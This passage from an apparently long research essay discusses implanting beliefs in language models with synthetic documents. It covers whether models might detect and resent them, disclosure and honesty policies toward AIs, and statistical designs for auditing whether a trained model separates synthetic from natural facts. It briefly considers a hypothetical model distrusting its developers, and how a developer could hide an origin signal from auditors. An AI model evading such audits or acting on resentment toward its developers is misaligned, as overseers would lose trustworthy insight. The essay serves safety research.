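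The author accepted the point about timing but thought the difference between data that build skills and documents that seem to describe the world would matter to models. The author also suggested that as models' knowledge becomes more coherent, stories about well-behaved AI could stand out the way egregious claims already do.

The first two steps of the argument are the best supported. Models can recognise synthetic text, and under some conditions they learn less from a source that has been unreliable. No experiment supports the step from recognition to resentment. Slocum and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that more capable models will automatically resist implanted claims. In models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in these claims stayed level or rose with size, and the implanting method worked especially well on GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested. However,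 none of these models had a developed habit of questioning where its beliefs came from.

### The gap in scale

The author's strongest reply to Slocum and colleagues' evidence is that it comes from about 20 million tokens of finetuning, whereas alignment pretraining used 11 billion. That comparison needs some correction, because the 11 billion tokens are the whole generated collection, half of it about misaligned AI, and no upsampled model trained on both halves. The figure of about 20 million tokens is for one fact, and Slocum and colleagues' largest run implanted 40.

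| Experiment | Synthetic tokens seen by one model |
|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues (the post's estimate) | About 2 million |
| Slocum and colleagues, one fact | About 20 million |
| Slocum and colleagues, 40 facts for the adversarial probe | About 800 million |
| Tice and colleagues | About 5.5 billion |

The gap is still large, because the tests of credibility and disclaimers all used the smaller runs, but it is mainly a gap in breadth. Tice and colleagues generated roughly 2,800 aligned documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, so each scenario had far fewer documents than the 40,000 that Slocum and colleagues used for one fact. The model saw millions of documents only on the general theme that AI systems behave well. No one has tested whether a model is more likely to notice and discount a theme spread over that many documents than a single repeated claim.

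OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an experiment at an intermediate scale. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, and another copy on the same amount of their misaligned ones. They then trained both copies to reason. Afterward, the copies still differed in the expected direction on questions close to the documents, but not consistently in ordinary conversations or in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

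Both copies scored at least as well as an untreated model on every conversational test of alignment, which is some evidence against a backlash at this scale, although the researchers were not looking for distrust. On some tests, the model trained on stories of misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on good examples, so synthetic documents can have effects quite unlike their content. The researchers had no firm explanation for this result.

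### Telling the model what the documents are

Both sides of the dispute support telling models that the documents are synthetic and what they are for. The commenter who proposed this doubted that it would make the training less effective. A participant in the discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire* also suggested asking the current model whether it consents to a change in training, and giving explanations that would still hold up once the model knew their purpose.

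The experiments with warnings support the prediction that labeling documents as synthetic would do little to weaken their effect on a model's beliefs, at least for plausible claims. But if a model can train on thousands of documents marked as false and still believe them, it can probably train on thousands marked as synthetic without learning that they are synthetic. A developer who labels each story discloses its origin in the text, but the trained model may not be able to recall that origin later.

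Separate documents that explain the practice are more likely to work, because the model then learns the disclosure itself. The developer can check this by leaving the stories out of the prompt and asking the finished model how its developers used synthetic data. Results from Slocum and colleagues' models, which were trained on paraphrases of the blog post, suggest that general knowledge of the technique doesn't undo the beliefs it implants.

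The model would also have to believe the disclosure. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that developers control much of what a model sees and routinely test it with invented scenarios, so a model could reasonably doubt what developers tell it. The piece proposes a fixed policy on when developers must be honest.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) describes special tags that a company would reserve for statements it promises are not deceptive. The draft allows false statements inside the tags in pretraining data, so that models can learn from real discussions of the policy, including inaccurate ones. A company therefore couldn't use the tags to guarantee that a pretraining document is honest, but after training it could use them to tell the model which documents were synthetic.

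Such a policy would benefit if models could distinguish real online conversations from synthetic ones, which Forethought thinks advanced models may be able to do. This ability worries developers in other contexts, but here a model could use it to check that the public record of the company's promises is genuine.

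## How to audit a model after training

Before training, a developer can try to keep a model from learning which of its training documents are synthetic by making them indistinguishable from natural ones. In one idealised case, this would work completely.

### When swapping the labels changes nothing

Suppose that the synthetic and natural documents come from exactly the same probability distribution, in equal numbers, and that the developer shuffles them together before training. Each document $d_i$ has a label $y_i$ for its origin. Training uses the documents in their shuffled order and some random numbers $r$, but not the labels, so the trained model is

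$$M = \text{Train}(d_1,\dots,d_n;\,r)$$

Swapping the labels of one synthetic and one natural document gives a history that was exactly as likely as the real one and produces the same model $M$. No measurement of $M$ can distinguish the two histories, so a test that guesses labels from $M$ is right half the time on average. It might score 60% on one model by luck, but not over repeated shuffles. This holds for every possible test, including nonlinear probes and methods nobody has invented yet.

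The argument requires the two kinds of document to match in everything, including layout, number of copies and content. Content is the most obvious problem, because no ordinary recipe site gives 450 °F as the standard temperature for cakes. A claim like this can mark an article as synthetic even if the article imitates a web page perfectly.

The other problem is small regularities in the text, which are hard to avoid even without synthetic text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, compared C4 and FineWeb, which different teams filtered from the same public web crawls. A small classifier correctly identified the source of 88% of passages, while two machine learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%. After GPT-4o-mini had rewritten all the passages, new classifiers still reached 66%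 to 83%, depending on the rewriting instructions. A classifier trained on the original datasets could also identify which one a language model had been trained on from the text the model generated. Training can therefore pass on regularities that people barely notice, at least to a model's style.

### How weak evidence adds up

Checking documents one at a time can miss a difference that is clear across the whole corpus. Suppose that some feature, such as the share of words expressing surprise, is on average 0.02 standard deviations higher in synthetic documents. If the feature follows a bell curve, the best guess about a single document is right only 50.4% of the time. But the average over 40,000 independent documents has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{40{,}000} = 0.005$ standard deviations, so the difference has a z-score of

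$$z = \frac{0.02}{0.005} = 4$$

Chance alone would produce a z-score this high about once in 30,000 tries. The calculation assumes the natural average is known precisely. If the auditor has to estimate it from 40,000 web pages, the z-score falls to 2.8. It falls further if the generated documents share prompts and therefore vary together.

The general version of this result uses the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that TV limits the AUC of any detector on a single text. When TV is 0.2, even the best detector has an AUC below 0.7.

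Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a tester often has many texts from the same source. If the two distributions differ at all, the total variation distance between collections approaches 1 as the collections get larger. The number of texts needed is proportional to $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the distance for a single text, so halving that distance means the tester needs about four times as many texts. In the example above, the distance is 0.008 for one document but 0.95 for a collection of 40,000. With a collection that large, the best test could tell fully synthetic from fully natural text 98% of the time.

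Training can pool evidence in a similar way. Each document about a fact changes the same weights. Changes that all the synthetic documents cause add up in proportion to their number, while random differences between documents partly cancel. A regularity too weak to detect in any one document could therefore affect how the model represents a fact taught by thousands of them. Whether this happens has to be tested empirically, even if every document passes when checked individually.

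### Checking the whole corpus before training

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, pool evidence before training by scoring a whole corpus. They measure three things for each document:

- lexical diversity, because generated text tends to use a narrower vocabulary
- the frequencies of rare word sequences, because generated text tends to contain fewer of them
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is, because they tend to agree more about generated text

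They average each measure over the corpus to get a vector $f$ and compare it with clean reference text:

$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector for clean text and $\Sigma$ describes how the three measures vary together. Dividing by this variation avoids double-counting measures that overlap.

In tests on single documents from four small generators, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Each test used only 12 clean and 12 generated documents, and the AUC varied by 0.05 to 0.15 between repeated runs. Combining the measures hasn't yet been shown to help. On corpora that Myakala and colleagues contaminated with repetitive templates, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the amount of contamination, compared with 0.97 for lexical diversity alone. They haven't yet compared the combined score with existing detectors whose scores are averaged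 over a corpus.

The most useful lesson for an auditor is to set the threshold with clean documents that were not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. When Myakala and colleagues used the same 15 documents for both, they wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples, although they had aimed for 5%. When they set the threshold with a separate set of 100 clean documents, the rate was 4% to 7% in every domain. Most of these "human" samples came from templates, however, so the rates may differ on real documents.

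A corpus-level score can catch differences that checks of individual documents miss, but only in the features it measures. It doesn't measure training order or how often the model trains on each claim. A developer can use it to reject a bad corpus, but a model trained on a corpus with a good score may still internally separate synthetic from natural text.

### What a probe's accuracy proves

The same distance also sets the limit for a probe. Let $P$ be the distribution of activations for facts learned from synthetic text and $Q$ the distribution for facts learned from natural text. A classifier labels activations in some region $A$ "synthetic" and all others "natural". With equal classes, its accuracy is

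$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-Q(A)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(P(A)-Q(A)\bigr)$$

The best classifier chooses the region that makes $P(A)-Q(A)$ as large as possible, and that largest value is the total variation distance. The best possible accuracy is therefore

$$a^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this result for comparing sets of driving data, but it applies to any two distributions. They add that a particular classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance. For example, if a probe's true accuracy is 60%, the distance is at least 0.2. An accuracy of 50% gives a lower bound of zero, which adds no information because a distance can't be negative.

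To establish indistinguishability, an auditor would need an upper bound on the distance, and no probe can provide one, even if it fails completely.

A probe can detect a difference even when its accuracy is near chance. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, drew 10,000 points from each of two distributions that were identical except that 1% of the second came from a shifted cluster. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, a classifier was right 49.9% of the time, and the test at that cutoff found no significant difference (p = 0.65). With a cutoff of 0.7, the same classifier flagged only 88 points, but 75 of them came from the second distribution (p = 0.0009).

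Training might leave a strong origin signal on only a few synthetic facts, so auditors should look at the most extreme probe scores as well as overall accuracy. They should choose the score cutoff using separate facts, or use a method like Michel and Näf's that accounts for trying many cutoffs.

When a probe does succeed, a confidence bound shows how much it has established. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are its accuracies on natural and synthetic facts, a 95% lower bound on the distance is approximately

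$$A_0 + A_1 - 1 - 1.645\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard error of $A_0+A_1$. With 500 held-out facts from each source and 60% accuracy on both, this gives $0.6+0.6-1-0.05 = 0.15$. The auditor could report with 95% confidence that the distance is at least 0.15.

### A randomised design

There is no established protocol for testing a trained model for a learned origin signal, but the studies so far suggest a design:

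1. Collect about 1,000 facts that the starting model doesn't know, with several natural documents about each.
2. Have a language model rewrite every document, preserving its facts and approximate length.
3. Flip a coin for each fact. Heads means that the model will train on the original documents, and tails means that it will train on the rewrites. Leave out the unused versions.
4. Give every fact the same number of documents and the same number of passes, shuffle everything together with ordinary web pages, and train.
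5. Write neutral questions about the facts without looking at either version of the documents.
6. Record the trained model's activations at the end of each question, before any answer, and train probes to predict the coin flips. Test them on facts that the probes never trained on.

The coin flip recreates the conditions of the label-swapping argument. If origin had no effect on how the model represents a fact, the activations would be the same whichever way the coin landed, and reassigning the labels at random would show how well a probe does by chance. Truth can't separate the groups either, a factor Slocum and colleagues controlled for with implanted true facts. Shuffling rules out training order as an explanation.

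Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, shows how much random assignment matters. To detect whether a model had trained on a benchmark's questions, Braun first ran a classifier on the text alone, without the language model. The classifier reached 86% on a popular test set that splits Wikipedia passages by date, but only 51% on a benchmark whose questions had been added to the training data at random. In an origin audit, the same check would use the wording of the neutral questions and should also score near 50%.

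Subtracting the text-only accuracy from the probe's accuracy is an unreliable substitute for randomisation. When Braun tried it on simulated data with no real signal, the test raised a false alarm between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many features the text-only classifier used. A more careful correction produced an estimate that varied more than the chance results it was supposed to adjust. When Braun included this uncertainty, a p-value of 0.0075 became 0.0745.

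Braun also recommends recording activations on the question alone, before the answer appears. A probe that uses activations from the correct answer may detect how well the model knows that answer, which could differ between the two groups for reasons unrelated to origin. Recording earlier reduces this problem, and checking that the model answers both groups equally well reduces it further.

The hardest part in practice is choosing how many documents to use per fact. With 20 documents of 500 tokens each, 1,000 facts need only 10 million tokens, about half of what Slocum and colleagues used for a single fact. A few examples can be enough when the subject is new to the model, as it was for the renamed people in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments. But weak evidence adds up much less over 20 documents. The difference of 0.02 standard deviations that gave a z-score of 4 with 40,000 documents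 gives only 0.09 with 20. A result at 20 documents per fact therefore can't be carried over to ordinary SDF. The developer should repeat the test with more documents per fact, and fewer facts, to see whether a signal appears.

A second training run with every coin flip reversed would also help show whether a probe detects origin or only recognises certain subjects. Each fact would then be natural in one model and synthetic in the other, so a probe trained on the first model would still give the right labels in the second only if it detected origin.

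### Controls for a probe that fails or succeeds

As a positive control, the experimenter could include a third group of facts in training, taken from natural documents with an added marker word, and test whether a second probe can separate these facts from those in unmarked natural documents. If the probe can't, the main test is probably too weak for a null result to mean much.

The tag's position matters, as it did for Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reliability tags. A masked tag at the start of each document, like DOCTAG, might not teach the model to link the fact back to the tag. A better positive control would place an unmasked tag just after the claim. Tagging all the documents about some facts, but only 10% or 30% of those about others, would show how weak a signal the probe can detect.

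A probe should perform at chance on both negative controls, which are the model before training and shuffled labels. The experimenter has to fit a new probe after each shuffle. In Braun's simulations, a method that resampled the test items but kept the same probe had a false-positive rate of up to 9% when the nominal rate was 5%, while refitting the probe kept the rate at about 2%.

Shuffled labels are related to an older method for validating probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reads them from a model's activations or learns them itself. In their control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

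| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network could do almost as well on meaningless labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines selectivity the same way and gives the same reason for measuring it.

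For an origin audit, the experimenter would give each fact a random label and use that label for every question about the fact. If the probe is then tested only on facts left out of its training, accuracy clearly above chance points to a leak in the procedure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control, shuffling the labels of whole sequences, in small models trained on formal tasks. On a task with two equally common answers, the control probes had accuracies between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes came close to 100%.

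*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. The activations identify the word, so a probe may be using information from the model even when the labels are random. This makes selectivity hard to interpret when the same words appear in training and testing. The problem matters much less with held-out facts, because a probe can't predict their random labels from what it learned in training.

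Read together, the controls determine what the main result means.

| Planted tag | Negative controls | Synthetic against natural facts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | At chance | Above chance | The trained model holds information linked to origin |
| Detected | At chance | At chance | Any signal is probably weaker than the tag, or in a form the probe can't detect |
| Missed | At chance | At chance | The test is too weak to support a conclusion |
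| Either | Above chance | Either | The procedure has a leak |

### How many facts the test needs

If a probe gets half of $n$ independent test facts right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is approximately

$$50\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}$$

The last column of this table gives the true accuracy at which a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the signal 80% of the time.

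| Test facts | 95% interval around 50% | Accuracy detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 76% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 62% |
| 300 | ±6 points | 57% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 54% |

With 20 facts, a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of 72%, which would be a strong signal. With 1,000 facts, the same result lets the auditor rule out a true accuracy above about 53%. Large tests are feasible if the facts are short and simple. In one experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested probes on activations for 3,200 people who were not in the probes' training data.

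The experimenter can test on all 1,000 facts by dividing them into five groups and holding out each in turn. Because the five probes share much of their training data, the simple interval is a little too narrow, and the shuffled labels give a more reliable reference.

These numbers refer to facts and not to questions, because the experimenter flips the coin only once per fact and questions about the same fact aren't independent. If there are $k$ facts with $m$ questions each, and the probe's results on two questions about the same fact have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

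$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose an auditor asks 40 questions about each of 20 facts. Treating the 800 results as independent would give an interval of ±3.5 points. If results for the same fact have a correlation of 0.5, the 800 are equivalent to only 39 independent results, and the interval is ±16 points. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 20. The simplest solution is to average the probe's scores for each fact and count each fact once. Niu and colleagues similarly combine the evidence from all the passages in a long document before testing it.

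For the same reason, 1,000 facts in one model still come from a single training run. A few more runs with new coin flips and new random seeds would show whether the result depends on that run.

### Testing for equivalence

A developer usually wants to show that a model does not separate the two kinds of text. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a test with too little data will usually miss a real difference. In equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to approve generic medicines, the auditor starts by assuming that a meaningful difference exists. The auditor chooses a margin in advance and claims equivalence only if the data rule out any difference larger than that margin.

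For example, the auditor might decide that an accuracy between 45% and 55% is close enough to chance. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between those limits. With 1,000 facts and an observed accuracy of 50%, the interval runs from 47.4% to 52.6%, so the model passes. With 100 facts and the same observed accuracy, it runs from about 42% to 58%, so the model fails. If the true accuracy is 50%, the audit needs about 860 facts to give the model an 80% chance of passing.

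The margin should depend on which risk the developer is worried about. An accuracy of 55% on individual facts might be harmless if the risk is that a model will reject one particular claim, but it would be less reassuring if the model could combine hundreds of weak hints to infer that its developers had planted a whole set of beliefs.

A model that passes with one probe may also fail with another. The auditor can state only that a given kind of probe, trained on a given amount of data, doesn't separate the facts by more than the margin. This result describes the probe's accuracy and doesn't set an upper bound on the total variation distance.

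### Nonlinear probes and the choice of layer

A linear probe would miss a signal that depends on a combination of features, or one that makes the synthetic facts vary less without changing their average. A small neural network could detect both, so it is a sensible second test. Hewitt and Liang's results show how easily such a probe memorises, but holding out whole facts prevents memorisation from raising its score. A nonlinear probe does usually need more training facts. In *Refit the Probe*, nonlinear probes sometimes did slightly better than linear ones and sometimes slightly worse, but the differences didn't change the paper's conclusion.

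An auditor should also test several layers, because information can be easy to read in one layer and absent from the next. But reporting only the best layer makes chance results look real. With 100 test facts and 80 independent layers, the best layer would reach about 62% accuracy by luck. Real layers aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, though still above 50%. To correct for this, the auditor can choose the layer and type of probe on one set of facts and test them on another. Alternatively, the auditor can repeat the whole search after every shuffle of the labels and compare the best real result with the best shuffled results.

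Braun's tests on real models show why a null result should be reported with a description of what the test could have detected. One model had trained on 1,000 benchmark questions 50 times each, yet the probe method found no significant sign of this. The method compares accuracy between layers, so a signal equally strong in every layer would have cancelled out. Braun rightly leaves open whether such models represent familiarity at all.

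### Auditing with partial access

The full design requires control over training, so usually only the developer can run it. An outside auditor can still run part of it.

| Access | Possible test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and the developer's list of coin flips | The full set of probes and controls | The auditor has to trust the list |
| Weights only | Train a copy on new randomised documents, then probe it | Shows what the model stores from new training, not from its original training |
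| Token probabilities | Predict the coin flips from the model's confidence in its answers | A difference in activations may not affect the outputs |
| Chat only | Compare self-reports and resistance to pressure between the two groups of facts | The model may hold information that it doesn't report |

The first arrangement needs planning. Braun recommends that benchmark creators set aside a random subset of questions from the start, so that later audits have a fair comparison. A developer could do the same with synthetic data by choosing a few hundred facts before training, assigning them at random to original or rewritten documents, and giving the auditor the list afterwards. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the list before training would prevent anyone from changing it later without being detected.

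An auditor who can see only token probabilities can record the probability of the correct answer and the uncertainty of the prediction for each fact, then train a classifier on these numbers to distinguish facts learned from synthetic text from those learned from natural text. Success would still show that the model separates the two groups, but failure would be weaker evidence against separation than a failed probe on activations, because the outputs contain only part of the information inside the model.

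If nobody assigned the facts at random, the auditor has to find synthetic and natural facts that are as similar as possible and accept some error. Niu and colleagues prove a bound on this error for their tests of training data. If the actual distribution of scores is within a total variation distance of $\delta$ from one that swapping would not change, the false-alarm rate rises by at most $\delta$. For example, when $\delta = 0.1$, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate would have a rate of at most 15%. But $\delta$ refers to all the scores jointly, so small differences between individual facts can add up to a large $\delta$ over a collection.

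None of these tests is reliable against a developer who wants to hide an origin signal. Braun notes that existing methods can remove a linearly encoded property from a model's activations while leaving its behaviour mostly intact. A linear probe would then find nothing, even if the information remained in a nonlinear form. An auditor who suspects this should try nonlinear probes and ask for a checkpoint saved before the developer modified the model.
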